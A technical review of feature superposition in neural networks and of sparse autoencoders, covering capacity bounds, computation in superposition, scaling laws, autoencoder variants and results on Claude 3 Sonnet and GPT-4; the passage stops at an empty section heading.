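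They also show that adding a bias and a ReLU after the inner product does not improve the growth rate. In the example of two features in one dimension, a ReLU readout recovered far more than a linear one, but it fails when both features are active. A guarantee for every input must hold in that case too, however rare it is.

Sparse optimisation instead searches, for each input, for a short list of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector, usually by minimising the sum of their absolute values. Classical results in compressed sensing show that a width of order k log(n/k) is then enough to recover every input exactly. The feature directions have to be known and suitable for this method. Random directions usually are suitable, but those in the triangle are not, because they sum to zero. The search also requires an iterative algorithm rather than one inner product.

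If a linear reader may sometimes fail, the width it needs does not have to grow as k². Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes which features are active and then draws the directions at random. The overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so the interference from k features grows as √k rather than k. Without noise, a width of (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ) keeps the error of every reading within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

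| Reader | Width that is enough | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear map | about k² log n | every input, to within ε |
| One fixed linear map | about k log n | a given set of active features, to within ε, with high probability |
| Sparse optimisation | about k log(n/k) | every input, exactly |

Suppose there are 100,000 features, ten are active, and errors of up to 0.5 are acceptable. Vompa's formula gives about 1,350 dimensions for a 99% chance of success, while the random construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 18,400 to cover every input. The results are compatible because the smaller layer will misread a few combinations of features, which only the second guarantee rules out. Which result better fits a language model depends on how often those combinations occur in text. Vompa's formula also assumes random feature directions, which is doubtful for trained networks, where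 the directions can depend on which features occur together.

In all three cases, the total number of features, n, enters only through a logarithm. Starting from 100,000 features, doubling n raises the k² log n width by 6%, while doubling k quadruples it.

### Computing with shared neurons

Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with m neurons computes only m linear readings. To use more than m features, the layer needs neurons that process several at once.

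Elhage and colleagues trained a small network with 40 hidden ReLU neurons to output the absolute value of each of its 100 input features, which can be positive or negative. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), separate circuits would need two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network shared neurons among features.

Elhage and colleagues call one recurring pattern in the weights asymmetric superposition. Suppose a neuron responds to features a and b, with input weights 2 and ½ and output weights ½ and 2, respectively. Each feature reaches its own output with strength 1, but a also adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the output for b, while b adds only ½ × ½ = ¼ to the output for a. With equal weights, both false contributions would be 1 and both would need correcting. Here, only the error in the output for b is large, and a second neuron that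 responds to a can cancel it by pushing that output below zero, where the final ReLU sets it to zero. This correction may also remove the output for b when both features are active.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied how to compute the AND of every pair of n features that are each 0 or 1, a task with many more outputs than inputs. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both inputs are 1. For 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

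In their construction, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it responds when at least two inputs in its subset are active. To read the AND of A and B, average all the neurons whose subsets contain both:

- If A and B are both active, each of these neurons outputs 1, plus 1 for every other active feature in its subset. Few of the subsets contain another active feature, so the average is only slightly above 1.
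- If A and C are active but B is not, the neurons output 0 unless their subset also contains C. If 50 neurons contain A and B, and two of those also contain C, the reading is 2/50 = 0.04.

For a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log n. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the theorem gives a width of about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both results apply to very large n. Shi and colleagues note that the first bound contains the factor log⁸ n, which is about 25 billion for a million features, using base-2 logarithms.

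Errors also grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert layers that round the readings back towards 0 and 1. They argue that, with these layers, a deep network of width m can imitate circuits about m^1.5 gates wide on all but a negligible share of inputs.

They also prove that a layer with random, untrained weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trained a small network on the same task, found a similar pattern of readout weights when the first layer was frozen at random values. A successful probe for "A and B" therefore doesn't show that training built a circuit for it.

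Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated more exact widths for a simpler reader. It adds the readings of two features, which without interference gives 0, 1 or 2, and compares the sum with a threshold. Each AND has its own output unit, so the saving is in the stored vector rather than in neurons. For random directions, and when log k is negligible beside log n, the required widths are:

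| Requirement | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero | 16k log n | 4k log n |
| All outputs are correct with probability approaching 1 | 8k log n | 2k log n |

A higher threshold helps because most pairs have at most one active member, so false alarms are the main danger. The two rows differ because errors come in clusters. Misreading one feature can cause errors in many of the pairs that include it, so a few inputs with many errors can keep the average number of errors high even when nearly every input has none.

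### Why computing costs more than storing

If the number of active features is fixed, a layer can store which of N on-off features are active using a number of dimensions proportional to log N. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that computing N features takes far more neurons than storing them if the same architecture must be able to compute any of a large family of functions.

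One of their families consists of all orderings of N chosen pairwise ANDs. There are N! orderings, so the network's parameters need about N log N bits to specify which one it computes. A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices and a fixed precision can store a number of bits proportional to m², so m must be at least of order √(N log N). This growth rate stays the same if the network is allowed errors on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, as long as that share is below half.

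For a million outputs, specifying their order alone takes about 18.5 million bits, enough to fill a square matrix with about 1,500 rows at eight bits per weight. A layer of width m can store a number of features exponential in m, but it can compute at most about m²/log m of them in this sense. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to this limit. It uses about √N log N neurons and computes every such list exactly, as long as at most two inputs are active.

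The construction of Hänni and colleagues uses fewer neurons than this lower bound seems to require. With superposed inputs, it computes about n²/2 outputs at a width of about √n, which is roughly the fourth root of the number of outputs. The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to learn any function in the family, and a particular function can need far fewer neurons. The construction always computes the same function, all the pairs, so its parameters don't have to select one list from many.

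### Did a trained network compute more functions than it has neurons?

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have found a network that learned such weights. It had 50 hidden ReLU neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computes half of these functions perfectly and ignores the others has an average loss of 0.0833 per feature, after adjusting for how often features are active, and the trained network had a lower loss.

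Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network embedded its 100 inputs as random directions in 1,000 dimensions, carried them past the neurons on a residual connection, and read them out along the same directions. Because random directions are not exactly perpendicular, each input leaked slightly into the others. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting this leak, so their task was really to fit

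y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a fixed grid of numbers that mixes the inputs. With M set to zero, the trained network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing and then retrained without it went straight back to the baseline loss. The advantage also increased with the size of M, up to a point. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained weights: a solution they built by hand from M beat the baseline but did not match the trained network. Still, the original result is no longer good evidence of computation in superposition.

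In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then changed the loss and removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing. (Heimersheim also worked on the two earlier studies.) Under squared error, the network still learned half of the functions and ignored the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Halving an error divides its square by 4 but its fourth power by 16, so the fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. Every other exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

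The solution resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature activates a particular set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the sets identify the features by moving one feature's activation values onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the largest output was then the one for the second feature. A simplified network with the same sets but only three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network, and the best baseline without shared neurons had about 26 times the loss.

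A single active feature comes out at about 81% of its correct value, because shrinking every output also shrinks the false signals on inactive features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found equally shared errors in a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, but did not check whether that network used the same mechanism.

These experiments are good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in one layer, on one task, with a suitable loss, but weak evidence about how common it is. Squared error was enough to make features share dimensions in the toy models of storage, but it was not enough here. Language models use yet another loss, and their task is much less uniform than computing 100 copies of the same function.

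### Does superposition explain why wider models have lower loss?

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size, a pattern called a neural scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that the geometry of overlapping features partly explains this pattern.

They used the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and varied the weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the network stored the most common features and dropped the rest. Its loss then depended on how common the dropped features were, and followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

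With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came mainly from overlaps between features. By the Welch bound, squared overlaps are about 1/m when the number of features n is much larger than the number of dimensions m, so the loss should be proportional to 1/m. The toy networks followed this rule for many distributions of feature frequency. When the frequencies fell off very steeply, the loss dropped faster than 1/m.

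Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and its row in the model's output matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They fitted the loss with

L = C/m^α + a constant

where the constant covers loss that does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of text. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred a similar value of 0.88 ± 0.06. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width reduces the first term to 53% of its value, compared with 50% if the loss were exactly proportional to 1/m.

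The match is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The overlaps in the output matrix would look much the same if training had done nothing to arrange them. The measurements also use tokens as a stand-in for features and come only from the output matrix, so they don't cover the more abstract features that the middle layers may represent.

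Depth is a further problem, because larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider, and extra layers should also lower the loss. Liu and colleagues assume that depth's contribution falls at a similar rate to width's, but they do not know its form. They also have not fully solved their toy model, and their rule for the exponent is based partly on simulations. A direct test of the explanation would be to change the overlaps in language models of the same width and depth and check whether the loss changes as predicted. So far, Liu and colleagues have varied superposition at a fixed width only in the toy model.

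## How does a sparse autoencoder separate overlapping features?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition: train models that have none, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two by training models with less superposition and then looking for the directions. They expected a model without superposition to perform worse because it would have to drop many features. Searching an ordinary model doesn't affect its performance, but nobody knows in advance how many directions it contains, and the search has to cover a huge number of activation vectors.

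Bricken and colleagues tried to build models without superposition but gave up because the usual loss for language models can favour polysemantic neurons even when there is no superposition. Squared error doesn't generally have this bias, so a second network trained with squared error to reconstruct the model's activations might separate features that the model mixes.

Finding the feature directions is a sparse coding problem, like the one Arora and colleagues had solved for word vectors. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms but settled on the sparse autoencoder, a simpler method that Lee Sharkey and colleagues had already tried on a one-layer transformer. It can train on billions of activation vectors. Its limited power is also an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model's own layers could never extract. A sparse autoencoder computes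 features with one linear map and a ReLU, much as those layers do.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

Each entry of z is the value of one latent. With m dimensions and F latents:

- E, the encoder, has F rows and m columns. Row i is the direction along which the autoencoder reads latent i.
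- D, the decoder, has m rows and F columns. Column i is the direction dᵢ that latent i adds to the reconstruction ĥ. These columns together are the dictionary.
- c holds one bias per latent.
- b is a fixed vector, which the autoencoder subtracts at the start and adds back at the end.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c on recorded activation vectors, without changing the language model. It reduces the average of

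L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the latent values, which are never negative. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The columns of D must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty by halving every latent value and doubling the length of every column, without making the latents any sparser.

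A small example uses the three directions at 120 degrees from earlier, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), as both the rows of E and the columns of D, with the biases set to zero. The activation vector is (−1, 1.73), which is twice the second direction.

1. The inner products with the three rows are −1, 2 and −1.
2. The ReLU changes these to 0, 2 and 0, so one latent out of three is active.
3. The decoder multiplies the second direction by 2, which gives back (−1, 1.73).

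The values 0, 2, 0 and 1, 3, 1 rebuild the same vector because the three directions sum to zero, so reconstruction error alone can't distinguish them. The sparsity penalty is 2λ for the first set and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is sparser.

In this example, each latent has the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, but that is often a poor choice when features overlap. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that were further apart, which reduces false readings. In a replication published with their article, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions.

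### Shrunken values and dead latents

The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many latents are active, but it also shrinks the values of the active ones. In the example, if the active latent has value a, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best value is 1.9 instead of 2. The blog post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* gives this derivation and points out that the penalty subtracts the same amount regardless of the feature's true strength. Weak features therefore lose a larger share of their value, and those below λ/2 disappear.

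The post also measured this shrinkage in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructed vectors were on average less than 90% as long as the originals. The derivation predicts equal shrinkage for rare and common features, but frequently active latents needed more correction, so the derivation doesn't fully explain the shrinkage. Retraining the decoder without the penalty, with an adjustable scale for each latent, undid only 24% of the damage that the reconstructions did to the model's predictions.

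Another problem is dead latents, which stop activating during training. A latent that outputs zero on every input gets no gradient through the ReLU, so ordinary training can't revive it. Bricken and colleagues checked for dead latents four times during training and pointed each one at an activation vector the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents died without precautions. They started the encoder and decoder with matching directions and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error. This left only 7% dead, even in their largest autoencoder.

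### Choosing which latents are active

Later designs avoid shrinkage by separating two decisions, which latents are active and how large their values are. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the L1 penalty but applied it only to the choice of latents. Their autoencoders needed about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction. Three other designs change the rule for which readings survive:

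| Variant | A reading survives if it is | Sparsity penalty | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | above zero | sum of latent values (L1) | varies |
| TopK | among the k largest for that token | none | k |
| BatchTopK | among the Bk largest in a batch of B tokens | none | k on average |
| JumpReLU | above that latent's own threshold | number of active latents (L0) | varies |

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted from earlier work on autoencoders, keeps a fixed number of latents, k, so training only has to reduce reconstruction error. To test for shrinkage, they fixed which latents were active and searched for the values that would best reconstruct each vector. These values tended to be higher than the actual ones in ReLU autoencoders, but not in TopK autoencoders.

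TopK keeps the same number of latents, k, for every token, although some tokens probably involve more features than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit across a batch, so k becomes the average number per token. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, with activations of 5, 4, 3 and 2, 1, 0.5. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 1 for the second, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest activations in the batch, 5, 4, 3 and 2. In a trained autoencoder, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so a token's latents no longer depend on which other tokens are processed with it.

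JumpReLU uses a threshold from the start. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains why this helps. Suppose a latent reads 2 when its feature is present but sometimes reads 0.3 when it is absent. A ReLU lets the false 0.3 through. Lowering the bias by 0.3 would remove it but also reduce the true reading to 1.7, the same trade-off as with the pentagon in the toy model. A threshold just above 0.3 removes the false reading and leaves the true one at 2.

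The threshold is harder to train. For almost every input, changing it slightly has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate how the average loss would change, using the readings in a narrow window around the threshold.

At the same sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B at least as accurately as TopK. BatchTopK did better than both on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU but usually harmed the model's predictions more. These results don't show that the newer designs find better features. In the Gemma 2 9B study, people and language models judged randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU, TopK and gated autoencoders to be about equally interpretable. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability.

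### The first results on language models

Bricken and colleagues chose a small model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. Their analysis excluded 168 dead latents and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways.

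One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron most similar to it in activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues also tried an early form of single-feature steering, in which they fixed latents at high values, and the model generated text that matched their interpretation of each latent.

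They picked that example because it was easy to check, so they also tested how interpretable a typical latent is. One author scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which, giving each up to 14 points for how well an explanation fitted its activations and the tokens it promotes. The scorer looked at weak activations as well as strong ones to avoid judging only the clearest cases. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning the scorer couldn't guess what the typical neuron represented.

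This is a large difference, though it rests on one person's judgement. An automated test also favoured the latents. The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron, then used the explanation to pick out the tokens that latent or neuron promotes. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

To test whether the latents reflected patterns in text rather than anything the model had learned, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled. The resulting latents mostly responded to single tokens or to sets of contexts that made no sense to the researchers. The trained model therefore contributes much of the structure, at least in this case.

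*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. The dictionaries had between half and eight times as many latents as dimensions, and each latent used the same direction to read the activation and to reconstruct it. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of a latent from text on which it was active, and GPT-3.5 used that explanation to predict the latent's activity on other text. The latent's interpretability score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

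In early layers, latents scored far higher than the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by PCA or independent component analysis (ICA). In layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they scored little better than the alternatives. Scores also varied widely between latents, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five in one dictionary.

Dictionaries with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions had similar scores, so interpretable latents alone are not evidence of superposition. The larger dictionaries did reconstruct the activations more accurately.

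Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the model's output. They gave the model sentences in which it has to name the person who receives something, then replaced some latent values with those from a sentence about a different person. Changing a few latents moved the output closer to that of the other sentence than changing the same number of PCA directions did. In another test, removing a latent that responds to certain apostrophes mainly made a following "s" less likely.

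The reconstructions still missed a good deal. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text and is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between. In the one-layer model, the dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the neuron layer provides, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

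### Latents that split

A feature can appear as one latent or several, depending on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters in base64, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

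The division into letters and digits was useful for prediction because the model's tokeniser usually joins neighbouring digits into a single token, so another digit is unlikely to follow a single-digit token. The latent for digits therefore gives much less support to digits as the next token.

Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suggest that a model may have clusters of closely related features, which a small dictionary summarises and a large one separates. If so, choosing the wrong dictionary size does little harm. Alternatively, there may be no definite number of features to find. *A Is for Absorption* describes a related but more serious problem, in which latents that seem to represent a single feature fail to activate in cases where they should.

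### What the method assumes

The equations build in the assumption that features combine linearly, because the decoder can only add directions together. Each latent also has a single direction and a single value that is never negative. A circular feature, such as one for the days of the week, doesn't fit this format, so the dictionary would have to approximate it with several latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest that multidimensional features may be a reason why latents keep splitting.

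Sparsity is also an assumption, and the penalty can make the latents sparser than the model's own features. Suppose a model represents the word "the" and the topic of physics by perpendicular directions of length 1. On the word "the" in a physics text, two latents with value 1 would add a penalty of 2λ. One latent pointing halfway between the two directions would rebuild the same vector with value 1.41 and add a penalty of only 1.41λ. A large dictionary can therefore reach a lower loss by including a latent for "the" in physics, even if the model has no such feature. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts in one dictionary. They think the model probably does represent some of these combinations separately, because that allows sharper predictions than adding the effects of word and topic.

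A standard sparse autoencoder also processes one layer and one token at a time, so it cannot detect that a feature is spread over several layers or continues from one token to the next. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that BatchTopK training amounts to assuming that latent values on different tokens are independent, which is rarely true of neighbouring words.

The method also assumes that the activations alone are enough to identify the features, since the loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with a vector. Bricken and colleagues used this to check their latents, reasoning that if latents found without that information still have sensible effects on the output, the model probably uses them. But squared error weights every part of a vector equally, so an autoencoder can miss a small component that strongly affects the model's behaviour.

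A good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible direction. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent but reveal nothing about the model. Real dictionaries are finite, but the choice of size and sparsity still affects which latents appear. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and looked for a sharp bend in reconstruction error that might mark one correct description of the activations. They found that the error changed smoothly with the number of active latents.

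## What did sparse autoencoders find when scaled to production models?

By early 2024, sparse autoencoders had worked on small language models, the best studied of which had a single layer. Commercial models have far more features to find, and it was unclear whether the method would still produce interpretable latents without requiring too much compute. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had applied it to the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers used, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Gao and colleagues published results on GPT-4 the following month.

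### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The stream has fewer dimensions than a layer of neurons, so training takes less compute. Using it also partly avoids what they call cross-layer superposition, in which a model spreads one feature over several layers, because the stream contains the parts of a feature that earlier layers wrote, but not those that later layers add.

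They used ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and trained dictionaries of three sizes:

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

A latent is considered dead here if it stayed at zero across a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

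The compute needed for a training run is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so with fixed compute, a larger dictionary must be trained for fewer steps. To find the best split, Templeton and colleagues varied both numbers over a wide range. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power of the compute. The best numbers of latents and steps also grew as powers of the compute, with latents growing somewhat faster. Because compute is proportional to the product of the two, their exponents must add up to 1. With 100 times as much compute, the best split should therefore have a little more than ten times as many latents and a little less than ten times as many steps.

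They used this analysis to decide how long to train the largest dictionary. They wanted interpretable latents, and the loss is only a proxy for that. In their experience, a low loss tended to go with interpretable latents, at least at the L1 penalty strength they chose, but they had no independent standard for a good dictionary.

### What the latents respond to

One latent in the largest dictionary is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and weakly active on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Another responds to neuroscience and, less strongly, to psychology and philosophy of mind. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for transport infrastructure responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

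Templeton and colleagues measured specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the latent is active, by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare a latent's description with about 1,000 passages that activated it. Opus scored a passage 0 if the description had nothing to do with it and 3 if the description cleanly identified the activating text, with 1 and 2 for looser matches. Strong activations scored high for all four latents they tested this way, and weaker activations scored lower.

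"Scaling Monosemanticity" lists several possible reasons why weak activations scored lower. They may reflect low confidence that the concept is present, or may mark related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly. Interference between overlapping features in the model itself would also cause weak false activations. The scores alone can't distinguish these causes, so they are not evidence of interference in particular.

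Templeton and colleagues chose the four latents because they were easy to interpret, so they also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. In an automated test like that of Cunningham and colleagues, Opus's predictions were on average significantly better for latents. The latents were also not just copies of neurons. For 82% of a random sample from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the latent.

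Sensitivity, or whether a latent is active whenever its concept is present, is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language tested. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. This is some evidence that the latent reflects a representation the model shares between text and images, because an autoencoder that had only learned patterns in its training text would have no reason to respond correctly to images.

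Some latents track more abstract properties. One was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid arguments in function calls, so "error in code" describes it better than "typo". Another responded to the names of functions that add numbers, including one that adds only by calling another function. Clamping latents like these usually changed the model's output to match what the latent represents. When the bridge latent was clamped to ten times its highest recorded value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

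The latents most active on a text are not always the ones that most affect the model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and measured how much each latent raised the likelihood of "sad" relative to "happy". Of the two latents with the largest effect, one responded to a wish to be alone and the other to sadness. Among the three with the highest average activation (excluding those that respond to the start of the text), one responded to the word "be" in "want to be" and another to the word "alone".

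They also found latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias. They warn against reading much into this, since a model trained on human writing will represent lies even if it never lies itself.

### Which concepts have their own latent?

Larger dictionaries split the same concept into more specific latents. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. This is the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues saw in a one-layer model. Larger dictionaries also contain latents for concepts that the smaller ones lack. For example, the middle and largest dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes, while the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seem unrelated.

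To measure coverage, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each one, and a person judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. By this test, the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, even though the model can list every borough and, for many areas, name dozens of streets.

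Whether a concept has its own latent depends strongly on how often it occurs in text. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common elements almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

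By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If each latent also needs a fixed number of training examples of its concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, so compute grows with the square of the dictionary's size. Going from 12 million to a billion live latents would then take about 7,000 times as much compute, assuming the share of dead latents stays the same.

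This rule has some weaknesses. The frequency counts come from searching for each name as a separate word, so the count for "lead" the metal includes uses of "lead" the verb. The autoencoders were also trained on text much like Sonnet's training data, so the experiment cannot show whether a concept has to be common in the model's data or in the autoencoder's. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

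Templeton and colleagues think their dictionaries are quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of containing every feature in the model, though they have no estimate of the total. With their methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

### Scaling laws on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, taken from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Few of its latents were dead, so it had more live ones than Anthropic's dictionary of twice the size. Some latents respond to the same concept in several languages, and others to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But they judged that a large share of random activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning well enough.

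They object to choosing the dictionary size that gives the lowest error for a given amount of compute, as Templeton and colleagues had done with their loss. A larger dictionary has more latents to choose from, which makes reconstruction easier even if the latents are no better. They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped falling. The number of tokens this took grew as F^0.65, where F is the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary required about 57% more data. They expect this trend to end at some point, because otherwise each latent would get fewer and fewer examples to learn from.

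With k active latents per token, the error after full training closely followed

L = 0.61 k^0.26 F^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 k^(−0.085)

Here L is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation, so it is the share of variance left unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second contains no F, so adding latents does not reduce it. The formula gives these values:

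| Latents | 32 active per token | 128 active per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| no limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, about two-thirds of the error at 16 million latents comes from the constant term. (The 16 million row is the formula's prediction, because Gao and colleagues could not afford to train their largest dictionary to the end.)

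The constant term surprised them, because an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything, so the error should eventually reach zero. But the formula fitted the data much worse without a constant. They tentatively suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that a sparse dictionary can barely compress some of these components.

To see how this would look, they trained autoencoders on random Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as in GPT-2 small. The error fell as F^(−0.04) on the noise, compared with about F^(−0.26) on GPT-2 small's activations. At these rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and 34 million times as many for noise. The error from a noise-like component in the activations would therefore look constant at any practical dictionary size. Noise could produce the constant term, but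 other structure that is hard to express with a few directions might do the same.

In a series of models built like GPT-4, the larger ones also needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. A dictionary sized for one model may therefore be too small for a larger successor.

### What the missing part costs the model

To measure how much the reconstruction error affects the language model, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their largest autoencoder. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

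The comparison with pretraining compute is more informative than a more common measure, because the last few per cent of the reduction in loss take the most compute. The more common measure compares the loss after substitution with the loss after setting the activations to zero. Setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. By this measure, the same autoencoder's reconstruction preserves 98.2% of the model's performance.

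Gao and colleagues also tested dictionaries on GPT-2 small by removing one latent at a time and measuring how widely the effect spread over the scores of possible next tokens, at the same position and later ones. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of these scores, which is much less than the roughly 60% for removing a coordinate of the residual stream but still a lot for a single concept.

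### An error that is partly predictable

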